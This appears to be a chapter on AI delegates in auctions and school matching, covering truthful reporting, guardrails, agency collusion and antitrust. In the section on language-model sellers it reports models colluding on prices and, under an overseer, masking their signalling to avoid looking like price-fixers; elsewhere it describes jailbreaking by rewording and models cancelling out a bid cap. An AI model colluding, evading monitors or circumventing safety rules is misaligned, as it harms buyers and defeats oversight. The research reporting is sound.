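Alimohammadi and colleagues set a demanding standard. Honesty passes only if its worst equilibrium is at least as good as the best equilibrium after any lie, a comparison much like the one in obvious strategyproofness. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, object that this comparison can't rank an advertiser's possible reports consistently when each of them has several equilibria. They propose comparing like with like:

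- Under the risk-averse test, the worst equilibrium after an honest report must be at least as good as the worst after a lie.
- Under the optimistic test, the best equilibrium after an honest report must be at least as good as the best after a lie.

The second-price auction passes both tests for advertisers with a target cost per sale. If the autobidders must bid uniformly, the proof covers only two advertisers. The proof doesn't cover budgets. It also leaves out reports above the true target, because they could make the advertiser overpay.

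The shoe example shows how much the choice of test matters. Alimohammadi and colleagues state that 70 sales is the only equilibrium outcome when North reports $0.40, but their argument requires that autobidders never bid less than $1 per expected sale. Liaw and Zhu assume only that autobidders never bid less than their reported target. Under that assumption, there is another equilibrium in which North bids $0.90 per expected sale and South bids $4. South wins all three searches for $81, which is within its target, and North gets nothing. Both these bids and the bids that give North 70 sales are equilibria whether North reports $0.60 or $0.40.

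| North's report | Possible sales for North |
|---|---|
| $0.60 (the truth) | 0, 40 or 70 |
| $0.40 | 0 or 70 |

With either report, the worst outcome is 0 sales and the best is 70, so North has no reason to lie under either of the weaker tests. But these tests compare only the worst and best outcomes, so they give North no reason to stay honest if it has seen that the autobidders usually settle on 40 sales.

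The proof for autobidders that don't bid uniformly starts with the worst equilibrium for an advertiser who reports honestly, then constructs an equilibrium that is no better for the same advertiser if it lies. In the constructed equilibrium, the winners of many searches bid an infinite amount. They can do this because a winner's own bid doesn't set the price it pays, and it stops anybody else from competing. Real autobidders are unlikely to bid this way, so the guarantee depends partly on outcomes that advertisers will probably never see.

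### Lying to an agent that learns

Both models assume that autobidders reach equilibrium immediately. In the second-price auctions that Kolumbus and Nisan studied, learning programs never settle on honest bids and the winner pays too little, so a user could gain by exaggerating their value to their own program.

In a first-price auction, the winning program must keep its bid just above the loser's, and the average price settles at the lower of the two reported values. For the users, this is effectively a second-price auction, so they should report their true values. The proof applies to learning programs that rarely repeat bids that have done badly, and it assumes that the bidding stabilizes.

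The advantage of first-price auctions disappears when there are two advertising slots. In simulations, the auctioneer received 31% of the total value when both users reported honestly, but only 11% when each user gave the report that served them best against the other's. In the second case, one user exaggerated as much as possible and the other understated somewhat.

The companion paper by Kolumbus and Nisan illustrates the logic with an example outside auctions. Two firms sell the same product, and the price is 1 minus the total quantity they produce. Each unit costs a firm 1/2 to make. Each firm tells its own learning agent this cost, and the agents choose the quantities.

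| Reported costs | Quantities | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 1/2 (the truth) | 1/6 each | 2/3 | 1/36 each |
| Firm 1 reports 3/8, firm 2 reports 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| Both report 2/5 | 1/5 each | 3/5 | 1/50 each |

Firm 1's lie makes its own agent produce too much. Firm 1 still ends up ahead because the other agent responds by cutting back; without that response, the lie would be a mistake. If both firms lie, both earn less than if both had been honest, but a firm that stayed honest while the other lied would earn even less.

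*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) proves that when agents can pay each other, the user with the highest value in a second-price auction can use payments to teach rival agents to bid zero.

### Putting a number on the temptation

By Dube's theorem, the most an advertiser can gain by lying to its delegate is the delegate's within-range regret, which is easy to calculate in a simple auction. Suppose an item is worth 1 to an advertiser, the only rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the delegate bids whatever value the advertiser reports.

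In a second-price auction, a bid of b wins whenever the rival bids less, and the expected profit is b − b²/2. This reaches its maximum of 1/2 at b = 1. An honest report leads to that bid, so the advertiser gains nothing by lying.

In a first-price auction, a bid of b wins with probability b and earns 1 − b if it wins, so the expected profit is b(1 − b). An honest report leads to a bid of 1 and a profit of 0. Reporting 1/2 raises the expected profit to 1/4, so the advertiser gains 1/4 by lying.

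A delegate that always bids half the reported value reverses this.

| Delegate | Auction | Profit from honesty | Best reachable profit | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bids the reported value | second-price | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Bids the reported value | first-price | 0 | 1/4 (report 1/2) | 1/4 |
| Bids half the reported value | second-price | 3/8 | 1/2 (report 2) | 1/8 |
| Bids half the reported value | first-price | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

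Whether an advertiser benefits from reporting its value truthfully to an autobidder therefore depends on how well the autobidder's bidding rule suits the auction. In a first-price auction, the autobidder that bids half the reported value is the one that serves the advertiser's interests.

If the platform adds a safety rule that caps each bid at 40% of the reported value, the best bid in the first-price auction is still 1/2, so the advertiser reports 1.25, which raises the cap to 1/2. An honest report would produce a bid of 0.4 and a profit of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for the inflated report. Dube uses this example to show that a guardrail can make honesty less profitable than lying. The effect is small, however. With the delegate that bids the full reported value, the cap reduces the gain from lying from 0.25 to 0.01.

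### The guardrail trilemma

Dube generalises the example. A guardrail here is any rule that narrows what the delegate can do, such as a bid cap or a filter on a language model's output. It can have three properties, all measured against the best action that the principal could have reached without it:

- It is binding if an honest report no longer leads to that best action.
- It is truthful if no other report does better than an honest one.
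- It is capability-preserving if some report still leads to that best action.

A guardrail can't be binding, let some report still lead to the best action, and ensure that no report beats an honest one. If the last two conditions hold, the honest report must also lead to the best action, so the guardrail isn't binding.

The table shows three guardrails on a delegate that bids half the reported value in the first-price auction. The advertiser's true value is again 1, so the best bid is 0.5.

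| Guardrail | Bid after an honest report | Best reachable bid | Binding | Truthful | Capability-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bid above 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | yes | yes |
| Every bid cut by a fifth | 0.4 | 0.5 (report 1.25) | yes | no | yes |
| No bid above 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | yes | yes | no |

The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definitions, and its importance depends on its assumptions. One assumption is that there is a single best action. If two bids were equally good, a guardrail could move the honest advertiser from one to the other without harm. Dube's quantitative version handles this by showing that the lost capability and the gain from lying together are at least as large as the harm from moving the honest bid. In the example, the harm is 0.01 when the bid moves by 0.1 and 0.04 when it moves by 0.2, so a mild guardrail creates only a small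 incentive to lie.

The theorem also measures capability by what is best for the principal. When a rule protects the advertiser from overspending, losing the best bid hurts the advertiser. When a rule stops a user from harming somebody else, blocking the user's preferred result is the purpose, and a designer would gladly give up capability to keep honesty safe. Dube reads the trilemma as an explanation of why people "jailbreak" language models by rewording a request until the model produces something its safety rules were meant to prevent. On this reading, a guardrail is weak if it changes the answer to a plain request but a reworded request can still get the forbidden answer.

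A third assumption is that everybody else's delegate keeps acting the same way. Suppose two delegates can each join a shared project or work alone. The project pays 4 to each if both join and nothing to a delegate who joins alone, while working alone always pays 3. If the other delegate works alone, the best action is to work alone, so a guardrail that forbids joining counts as harmless. But the guardrail rules out both delegates joining, which pays 8 in total, and leaves them both working alone, which pays 6.

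A principal can exploit a guardrail only if they can find a report that gets around it and the system accepts that report. For example, the system might reject a report of 1.25 from an advertiser whose value can't exceed 1. Dube treats the difficulty of finding the report as a separate question.

### Twenty-five models and one invented cap

To test the theory, Dube had 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI bid for a client in a first-price auction in July 2026. The item was worth between 100 and 300 to the client, and the single rival's bid was uniform between 0 and 300, so the best bid was half the item's value. The models' only instruction was to maximise the client's expected profit. A cap they didn't know about then kept the first 40 of each bid and only 40% of the rest.

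Seventeen of the models bid exactly half the reported value every time. For a client who truthfully reports that an item is worth 200, they bid 100, which the cap cuts to 64. The client's expected profit falls from 33.3 to 29.0. Reporting a value of about 380 instead would restore the profit to 33.3.

With all 17 models, the client earned less profit by reporting its true value than it could have with the best report. The average loss was 5.79, about 15% of the best possible profit, and the best reports averaged 1.76 times the true value. The smaller models had lower losses, down to 2.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but only because their bids were less accurate.

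The 17 results are identical because once a model bids half the reported value, the cap determines the rest by arithmetic, so they are weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. The experiment shows that capable models bid well in a simple auction, as GPT-5-mini did in other laboratory auctions, and that Dube's cap has its intended effect. Dube states that the cap doesn't come from any model's own safety training.

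Variations on the test tell us more about the delegates:

- **Second-price auction.** Without a cap, honesty would have been best for all five models that Dube tested here. With the cap, the best report was on average 1.54 times the true value, so the cap alone created the incentive to lie.
- **Hard cap.** When no bid could exceed 40, honesty was the best strategy with all 25 models, but the client lost 16.2 on average, about 43% of the best possible profit.
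- **Cap explained to the model.** Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 worked out how much to raise their bids so that the capped bid came out right. GPT-4o, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash overcorrected and did worse than when they knew nothing about the cap.
- **Menu of permitted bids.** Four of the five models chose the best bid from a list of four, and GPT-4o chose one that was too high.

Dube takes the last result as evidence that clients can safely be honest when a delegate chooses the best permitted action, but not when a filter alters its choice afterwards. This principle follows from the theory, but the menu barely tests it, because the menu included the client's best bid and so ruled out nothing that an honest client wanted. The result with the explained cap deserves more attention, because the two models that served their client best did so by cancelling out the cap. If a cap exists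 to protect people other than the client, its designers might prefer a delegate that doesn't know the formula.

### When the platform runs both the auction and the bidder

Dube's results require the platform to follow its published rules, but they don't require the delegate to be loyal. (Whether anyone can check that an auctioneer follows its rules is a separate problem.) Google, for example, runs its search advertising auctions and also supplies software that bids in them for advertisers, and it earns more when advertisers pay more.

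In the shoe example, the platform could raise its revenue without breaking any rule. Suppose North honestly reports $0.60, and the autobidders reach the equilibrium in which North wins boots and sandals while South wins trainers. Together the shops pay $59.60. If the platform then raises North's bid to $3.50 per expected sale and South's to $1.82, the same shop wins each search, but the higher losing bids raise the total to about $112. Both shops now pay almost exactly their targets, and neither autobidder could win any more for its client.

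In the model of Alimohammadi and colleagues, this does no harm, because advertisers don't mind what they pay as long as it is within the target. A real shop in North's position would mind paying $42 for the same 70 sales it could have had for $27.60, though its account would show a campaign that had met its target. An advertiser that suspected this would report a target below its true limit, since the reported target also caps what the platform can charge.

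None of these studies shows that a platform does this. But Google recently changed how its autobidder treats a target. According to its *Changes to target based bid strategies*, before 17 August 2026 a campaign that used up its budget could pay much less per sale than its target. Since then, a campaign that had been paying $5 per sale against a $10 target should move towards $10 unless the advertiser lowers the target.

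Suppose such a campaign has a budget of $1,000. At $5 per sale it buys 200 sales. If it still spends the whole budget and the cost rises to $10, it buys only 100. An advertiser willing to pay $10 now does better by reporting $5, as Dube's theorem predicts for a delegate that isn't loyal. Google made the change to make costs more predictable, because under the old system a larger budget could make the cost per sale jump. It also gave advertisers six weeks with a tool that suggests new targets. The dispute is partly about what the target means. If it is the average cost an advertiser wants, $5 was the truthful report all along, but if it is the most the advertiser will pay, truthful reporting leaves the advertiser worse off under the new system. App campaigns and some video campaigns kept the old behaviour, so the same target can now mean different things in two campaigns run by the same advertiser.

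Independent bidders, which Kolumbus and Nisan expect to offer advertisers a better service, start at a disadvantage. Google's guide to its bidding software lists signals that only its own system can use when setting a bid, including the searcher's browser, operating system and language, and the exact words of the search. An advertiser may therefore do better with a well-informed bidder whose loyalty is doubtful than with a loyal one that has less information. An agency or independent tool that bids for several competing advertisers also has divided loyalties.

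Advertisers can partly test a delegate's loyalty. Dube proposes estimating its within-range regret by giving it many different reports and comparing the results, as in the experiment with language models. A large advertiser could run similar campaigns with different targets and see whether a false target regularly does better than the true one. The test is limited because rival autobidders react to the campaigns, and a small shop has too few sales to tell a real difference from chance. If a false target does regularly do better, this shows only that the delegate isn't serving the advertiser as well as it could. The cause could be a poor algorithm, a guardrail or the platform's own interest in higher prices.

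Such a measurement also applies only to the software version the advertiser tested. Dube suggests labelling each result with the version and measuring again once the delegate's behaviour has drifted too far. An advertiser who had tested Google's autobidder in July 2026 would have had to repeat the test in August.

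## Collusion when one delegate, or similar delegates, act for rivals

Strategyproofness only ensures that no participant can gain by misreporting alone. An agency that bids for two competing shops can change both bids at once, and a company that submits school rankings for thousands of families can change any number of them. A mechanism is group strategyproof if no set of participants can misreport together so that at least one gains and none loses. Several strategyproof mechanisms are not group strategyproof.

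### Two joint misreports

Suppose three shops value an advertising slot at 10, 8 and 5. In a second-price auction with honest bids, the first shop wins, pays 8 and gains 2. If one agency bids for the first two shops, it can withdraw the bid of 8. The first shop then pays 5 and gains 5, the second shop still gets nothing, and the seller receives 3 less. An ascending clock auction has the same weakness even though it is obviously strategyproof, because the agency can have the second shop drop out at the start.

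In the three-student example, deferred acceptance gives student a their second choice (X), student b their second choice (Y) and student c their last choice (Z). If c instead ranks Z first, a proposes to Y, b to X and c to Z, and nobody is rejected. Students a and b then get their first choices, and c still gets Z.

This works in general. If a student moves the school they would have got anyway to the top of their list, the old matching is still stable under the new lists. Deferred acceptance gives every student the best place they could have in any stable matching, so no student ends up worse off. But in the example the change overrides X's priorities, since X now admits b ahead of c.

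Student c gains nothing by helping. Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved in 1981 that under deferred acceptance no group of applicants can misreport so that they all gain. A delegate acting for c alone would therefore have no reason to put Z first, and doing so would be risky because it might be wrong about where c would end up. Suppose that a prefers Z to X. With honest lists, a goes to Z after losing Y, and c keeps X. If c's delegate had put Z first, c would have lost their favourite school. A delegate that also writes a's and b's lists can avoid this mistake, so a company with more clients can find more claims that are safe to give up. Families would then have a reason to choose the largest company.

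### Which mechanisms resist

Top trading cycles is group strategyproof. Students who leave in the first loop get their favourite schools, so they can't gain and would lose by giving up their places. Students who leave later get their favourites among the schools that remain, so the same reasoning applies to them. In the example, a and b already have their first choices, and c could get a better school only if one of them gave up their place.

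Serial dictatorship is group strategyproof for the same reason. Haluk Ergin proved that deferred acceptance is too, but only if the priorities are acyclic, and a city's school priorities usually aren't. The priority rule for two-way kidney swaps is not group strategyproof, as the example of the hospital that withheld two pairs shows. Neither are immediate acceptance and efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, because even a single student can gain by lying.

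A city that wanted protection against joint misreports could therefore choose top trading cycles, but it would have to accept some justified envy. Even then, a delegate could still hurt one client to help another. Suppose two clients choose first and second in a serial dictatorship. The first slightly prefers X to Y, while the second badly wants X. A delegate that tries to maximize its clients' total satisfaction might rank Y first for the first client. Group strategyproofness doesn't rule this out, because the first client ends up worse off.

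### Agencies that bid for competing advertisers

Advertising agencies have bid on behalf of rival clients for years. These agencies are companies whose staff use bidding software, so evidence about them concerns institutional delegates, not AI agents.

Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020), in *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*, worked out what such an agency can achieve. One auction they studied, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, extends the second-price auction to several slots. Each advertiser pays the total value that the advertisers below it lose because of its presence, and honest bidding is the best strategy for an advertiser that bids alone.

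In one example, five advertisers value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and four slots bring 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. An agency that represents the first and third advertisers lowers the third advertiser's bid from 3 to just above 2, which is enough to keep the third slot.

| Advertiser | Clicks | Payment if all bid honestly | Payment with the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (agency client) | 20 | 63 | 58 |
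| Second | 10 | 23 | 18 |
| Third (agency client) | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Fourth | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fifth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 96 | 86 |

Every advertiser keeps its slot, and the seller loses about a tenth of its revenue. Half of the saving goes to the second advertiser, which is not a client.

Google and Microsoft sold search advertising through a different auction, the generalised second-price auction, in which each winner pays the next-highest bid. It isn't strategyproof, so independent advertisers adjust their bids when the agency lowers one of its own. If the agency keeps its bids consistent with honest bidding, revenue in the example again falls from 96 to 86. If it doesn't, revenue falls to 82. The strategyproof auction is also open to collusion, but its revenue is no lower than the other auction's, and sometimes higher, because independent bidders have no reason to change their bids.

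The agency's interests can also conflict with a client's. In another of the paper's examples, an agency could raise its three clients' combined profit from 650 to 655 by pushing one of them down a slot, which would cut that client's own profit from 150 to 145. Decarolis and colleagues assume that the client would notice and leave, but a small shop that sees only its own account might not notice.

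### How much coordination there was

In *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2023), Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues looked for this behaviour in the records of a large, unnamed search engine. Their data covered 71 popular keywords on 12 days around the end of 2010. On each keyword, one agency bid for exactly two advertisers.

The test starts from the value per click that would justify each advertiser's bid. If everyone bids competitively, these implied values fall from each slot to the next. A coordinating agency lowers its second client's bid until that client seems to value a click no more than the advertiser just below it. One auction can't show whether the agency is coordinating bids, because the client might really value clicks that little. But the search engine's quality scores change constantly, and across many auctions a competitive bidder's implied value should stay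 above that of the advertiser just below it.

The test classified 39 of the 71 keywords (55%) as coordinated and 32 as competitive. In 36 of the 39, the coordination was the milder kind. The economists estimated that competitive bidding on those 36 would have raised revenue by up to 7.9% (95% confidence interval 5.3% to 10.4%). Nearly three-quarters of the difference came from independent advertisers, who paid less because the agency's bids were low.

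The 7.9% is an upper limit, because the data show only the most the agencies' clients would have paid. The 55% could also be too high. The test treated a keyword as mildly coordinated whenever the confidence interval for the gap between implied values included zero, so noisy data would count as coordination.

In *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, Decarolis and Rovigatti (2021) measured the effect of agency concentration across a much larger part of the market. They linked about 6,000 large American advertisers to their agencies and to nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions. Most agencies belonged to one of seven networks, and the four largest had about 70% of search volume between 2014 and 2017.

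Decarolis and Rovigatti studied 21 occasions when a network bought an agency. Such a purchase raises concentration in every market where the two had clients, and the network is unlikely to have made it because of prices in any one of them. Simply comparing concentrated markets with others would be misleading, since a keyword that suddenly becomes popular may attract both higher bids and a specialist agency. The average purchase raised the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration that runs up to 10,000, by 245 points, about as much as a merger of two networks that each have 11% of a market. Decarolis and Rovigatti estimate that an increase of this size cut Google's revenue by 11.3%.

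They did not see Google's accounts, so they estimated its revenue from average prices, search volumes and typical click rates. The fall in revenue came from lower prices per click, not from fewer keywords or searches. Their data don't show how the networks lowered prices. An agency can lower one client's bid or stop its clients from bidding on the same keywords. After the network MDC bought the agency Forsman, their clients no longer overlapped on most of the keywords they had shared, but after the larger network WPP bought SHIFT Communications, the clients still shared most of theirs.

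Agencies also did useful work for their clients, who went from bidding on about 250 keywords to nearly 500 after joining. Google bore the loss, and it had at least three-quarters of American search advertising revenue at the time, so Decarolis and Rovigatti describe the agencies as a possible counterweight to its power. They call their estimate short-run because Google later changed its minimum prices and reduced the number of slots.

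### One controller for many autobidders

Autobidders make this kind of coordination easy to automate. *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a third-party agent that manages several advertisers' autobidders in repeated second-price auctions. Each autobidder buys as much value as it can without its total payments exceeding the value it wins. In each auction, the agent lets only the client with the highest value bid.

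When only the client with the highest value bids and the others stay out, profits can rise or fall. If the second-highest client would have outbid the outsiders, the winner saves money. If an outsider's bid exceeds every client's value, an autobidder that bids too high may win at a loss, and it does so more often without its fellow clients there to outbid it. Guan and colleagues give a condition that compares two amounts, each averaged over all auctions. The first is how far the second-highest client value exceeds the highest outside bid, and the second is how far the highest outside bid exceeds the highest client value, with each counted as zero when it would be negative. They prove that every client's profit rises, whichever overbidding program the clients use, if the first average is at least as large as the second. With four client values and one outside bid, all spread evenly between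 0 and 1, the first average is larger by 1/6, so each client gains at least 1/24 per auction.

The proof assumes that all clients draw their values from the same range. If they don't, the group still gains under somewhat stronger conditions, but an individual client may lose. In *Coordinated Dynamic Bidding in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Budgets*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed rules for clients with budgets that leave each client better off than it could be alone.

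A shared delegate hired by the buyers pushes prices down, while one that belongs to the seller, such as Google's own autobidder, could push them up, as in the example of the two shoe shops.

### Programs that learn not to compete

Separate delegates can also end up coordinating. Early research on this used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of each action's reward and mostly repeats the best one. A 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and others found that Q-learning programs competing on price learned to keep prices high, and to punish a rival that cut its price, without being programmed to.

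In 2022 Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz ran similar programs in repeated auctions. The programs settled on bids well below their values in first-price auctions but not in second-price auctions. In a first-price auction, a bidder does best by beating its rival by only one small step, which helps the programs return to low bids after a burst of competition. Telling the bidders the lowest bid that would have won made the first-price auctions more competitive.

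The second-price auction did well here because the winner's own bid doesn't set the price, but this doesn't help when one agency controls two of the bids. It also doesn't lead every learning program to bid honestly. Kolumbus and Nisan's programs failed to do so in second-price auctions.

High prices can arise without collusion, which requires both sellers to take part. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) points out that one seller may price too high while the other responds as well as it can.

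### Language models as sellers

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, put language models on both sides of a simulated metals market. Five sellers could supply a lot for $80, and five buyers valued one at $100. Over 30 rounds, sellers posted asking prices and buyers posted bids. When a bid met an asking price, the two traded at the midpoint. The default model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers varied three things:

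- **Messages.** Sellers could or couldn't send one another a message each round.
- **Models.** The sellers were all GPT-4.1, all Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or a mixture of three and two.
- **Pressure.** Some sellers had a warning that an overseer was reading their messages. Others had a note from their chief executive that threatened to shut them down if they didn't keep their margins healthy. Some had both.

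| Condition | Average price | 95% interval | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | 86.18–89.69 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | 88.06–92.87 | $451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | 85.15–87.30 | $365 |
| Messages and executive's threat | $96.26 | 95.84–96.60 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and threat | $96.16 | 95.65–96.55 | $450 |
| All GPT-4.1 | $91.44 | 89.57–93.22 | $603 |
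| Three GPT-4.1, two Claude | $89.37 | 87.82–90.97 | $638 |
| All Claude | $88.63 | 86.33–90.97 | $536 |

Messages raised the average price by $2.81, though the intervals overlap. They also reduced the sellers' average profit, because sellers who hold out for a high price make fewer sales. The executive's threat had by far the largest effect, and the overseer made almost no difference once the threat was present.

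A second model read the sellers' private reasoning and scored how strongly they intended to coordinate. The scores were higher when sellers could exchange messages, and lower in later rounds when there was an overseer. After the overseer restricted the sellers' messages as a penalty, some kept trying to signal to one another within the restriction, and at least one planned its wording to avoid looking like a price-fixer. A lower score in a monitored market may therefore partly mean that the sellers had become more careful.

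The experiment treats $90 as the competitive price, but with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, each trading one lot, any price between $80 and $100 would balance this market. The differences between conditions are therefore better evidence than the distance from $90. The executive's note is close to an instruction to charge more, so the $96 price may show obedience as much as collusion. The result is worrying for buyers because the sellers were delegates doing what their principals asked.

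The models in that study date from early 2025. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and did not let the sellers send messages. Each seller set a price every period and saw its own sales and profit. "Patient" sellers were told to maximise long-term profit, and "short-sighted" ones to focus on immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
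|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices, one with less | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller version of the model | 21% |
| One patient model and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |

Sellers that shared a goal and the same information were best at keeping prices high, even when one model was much smaller than the other. In that case, the larger model led and the smaller one followed. With five sellers, the high prices mostly disappeared. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave the same main results and responded to instructions to avoid collusion, so the company that deploys an agent has some control over whether it colludes.

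In these markets sellers set their own prices, so the results don't carry over directly to auctions or school places. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, tested 20 models in a first-price auction. Even after accounting for the public information both had, bids from two separate deployments of the same model were slightly correlated (0.053), and this happened without any agreement. Deployments of different models showed no such correlation.

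In a strategyproof match with no limit on list length, two copies of one model should do no harm by acting alike, since both should submit honest lists. Neither copy would know when the other's client had a claim worth giving up. Advisers that send many Chinese candidates to the same programme act alike and may do harm, but they aren't colluding, because the crowding hurts their own users.

### What the law and the market's rules can reach

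If the shops that value the slot at 10 and 8 agree that the second will stay out, that is an agreement between competitors, the standard target of competition law. Using software to carry it out should make no difference. But the law does not always rule out agreements that restrict bidding. The US Federal Trade Commission ruled against the online retailer 1-800 Contacts over agreements with at least 14 rival sellers of contact lenses that restricted bidding on one another's brand names. A federal appeals court overturned the ruling in June 2021 because the agreements had settled trademark disputes and the court required fuller proof that they harmed competition.

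The case is harder if the shops never speak to each other but both hire the same agency. Decarolis and colleagues write that this is generally lawful in the United States and the European Union, because an agency is an independent company that can arrange its clients' bids as it likes. They name two possible exceptions. One is a "hub and spoke" cartel, in which advertisers choose a common agency so that it will coordinate their bids. The other arises under the rules on joint purchasing, and Decarolis and Rovigatti think this exception could apply in Europe to an agency with a very large market share.

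These are economists' readings of the law, and regulators have since brought a related case. According to Keppo and colleagues, the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted information sharing between competitors. In their own experiment, prices fell when one seller had less data than the other, which supports that approach. An agency that pools its clients' private data could face a similar challenge even if it never tries to fix prices.

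Separate companies that happen to use similar models are the hardest for the law to reach. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out, and it is unclear who is liable when no human intended to collude. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) notes that many jurisdictions ban only explicit agreements, while algorithms can coordinate through the market itself. When models send each other messages, as Agrawal and colleagues' sellers did, the messages may look like an agreement, but the companies that deployed the models may never have read them.

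The organisers of a market can act against collusion without proving an agreement. In the auction with values of 10, 8 and 5, a minimum price of 7 would limit the agency's saving to 1. The seller would need to know roughly what the slot was worth, and a minimum set too high would leave it unsold. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that sellers find it harder to coordinate when there are more of them or when their algorithms are more varied. Xu and colleagues recommend that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market. In the blockchain auctions they studied, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators.

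School authorities would have to rely on their own rules, since families competing for free places are not companies fixing a price. An authority could ask each family to name the company that drafted its list and to confirm the list before it is submitted. Confirming the list would at least give c a chance to notice that Z had moved to the top. An audit that compared the match only with the submitted lists would find nothing wrong.

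### When a shared mediator helps

The swap between a and b helps two students without hurting the third, which is a reason to welcome a delegate that can see several clients' wishes. The same reasoning applies in other settings. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that companies often choose AI agents that are good for them individually but bad for them jointly, and that a mediator should influence the choice.

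In one example, two companies send AI agents to negotiate a contract. Each company can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which strengthens its bargaining position. The example's numbers are invented.

| Choice | First company | Second company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each does what is best for itself: two cheap models and the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
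| Two expensive models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Mediator bans the tool: two cheap models | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Both companies would be better off if they used expensive models and no tool, but each could then gain by switching. Banning the tool produces the highest total welfare of the three, but leaves the second company slightly worse off. A mediator that aims at total welfare can therefore make some participants worse off, and the second company would have good reason to ask who chose that aim.

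A mediator can sometimes help without banning anything. Suppose two companies' agents need to use the same message format, but each company prefers a different one. If the agents choose the same format, the company that prefers it gains 5 and the other gains 3. If they choose different formats, each company loses 2. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, where both choose at random, the expected total is less than 2. If a mediator tosses a coin and recommends one format to both, the total is 8, and neither company gains by ignoring the recommendation.

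Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance is a mediator of this kind for school places. In the three-student example, it reaches the same result as a private delegate that ranks Z first for c. But it matters to c that the mechanism's rule is public and applies to every student, whereas the private delegate looks for claims that help its own clients. The mechanism also uses every student's list, so it avoids the guesses a private delegate may have to make about students who aren't its clients.

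Under both methods, c can still object that b, who has lower priority, now has the place at X. But in the versions of the public mechanism where students choose whether to consent, c can refuse on principle.

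## Checking that priorities were honoured

After a school match, a student knows the list they submitted, their own priority at each school and the place they got. They can't rerun the procedure, because they don't know the other students' lists. The school authority has all the data, but it may have made a mistake itself. Nearly all the evidence on who can check a match, and with what data, concerns school districts and transplant organisations run by people, not AI agents.

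### The cutoff check

If the authority publishes every school's cutoff, the priority of the last person admitted, applicants can check for justified envy themselves. They compare their priority with the cutoff at each school they prefer to the one they got. If their priority is higher, the school should have admitted them ahead of someone with lower priority. A school with empty seats should have admitted anyone who wanted a place.

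The table applies the check to the three-student example, using the correct priorities.

| What the city did | Result | Cutoff at X | Cutoff at Y | Who was owed a better place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | a at X, b at Y, c at Z | 1st in the order | 1st | nobody |
| Top trading cycles | a at Y, b at X, c at Z | 3rd | 2nd | c, who is 2nd at X |
| Deferred acceptance, with a clerk's error placing a above b at Y | a at Y, b at Z, c at X | 2nd | 2nd | b, who is 1st at Y |

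The second row doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule, because top trading cycles allows justified envy. The check is a fair test only where the authority has promised that no one will lose a seat to someone with lower priority.

In the third row, b can detect the error only if they know their correct position at Y. If the city's letter repeats the clerk's error, it will list b as second in the order and the cutoff as first, and b will have no reason to complain. Something similar happened in Boston in 2020, when the district wrongly rejected dozens of students from its selective exam schools. *Transparent matching mechanisms* (Möller, 2026) reports that a student's tutor found the fault by noticing that the official admission score didn't fit the student's grades. An external audit followed, but a similar error appeared in 2023.

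### What an authority could hide

Möller studies when participants can tell that an authority has departed from the rule it announced. A student has an innocent explanation for a result if the announced rule could have produced it for some set of lists from the other students. A departure is safe for the authority if every student always has an innocent explanation.

Möller proves that a departure from deferred acceptance is safe, meaning that no student can detect it, exactly when it still produces stable matchings. If a matching is unstable, at least one student can tell from their own list and priorities that deferred acceptance could not have produced it, whatever lists other people submitted. If it is stable, each student can explain it by supposing that everyone else got their first choice, because deferred acceptance would then have given the same result.

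So a city that announced deferred acceptance couldn't secretly use top trading cycles in the example, because c would object. But students wouldn't detect the reverse. Suppose the city announces top trading cycles but puts a at X and b at Y. Student a wanted Y but knows that b has top priority there, and can assume that b wanted it too. Student b can make the same assumption about a and X. Both would gain by swapping, but neither can tell that the city should have arranged it. Möller shows that every efficient and strategyproof mechanism has this weakness unless the students choose in turn. Boston's school committee raised a similar objection in 2005, that trading behind the scenes would make assignment less transparent.

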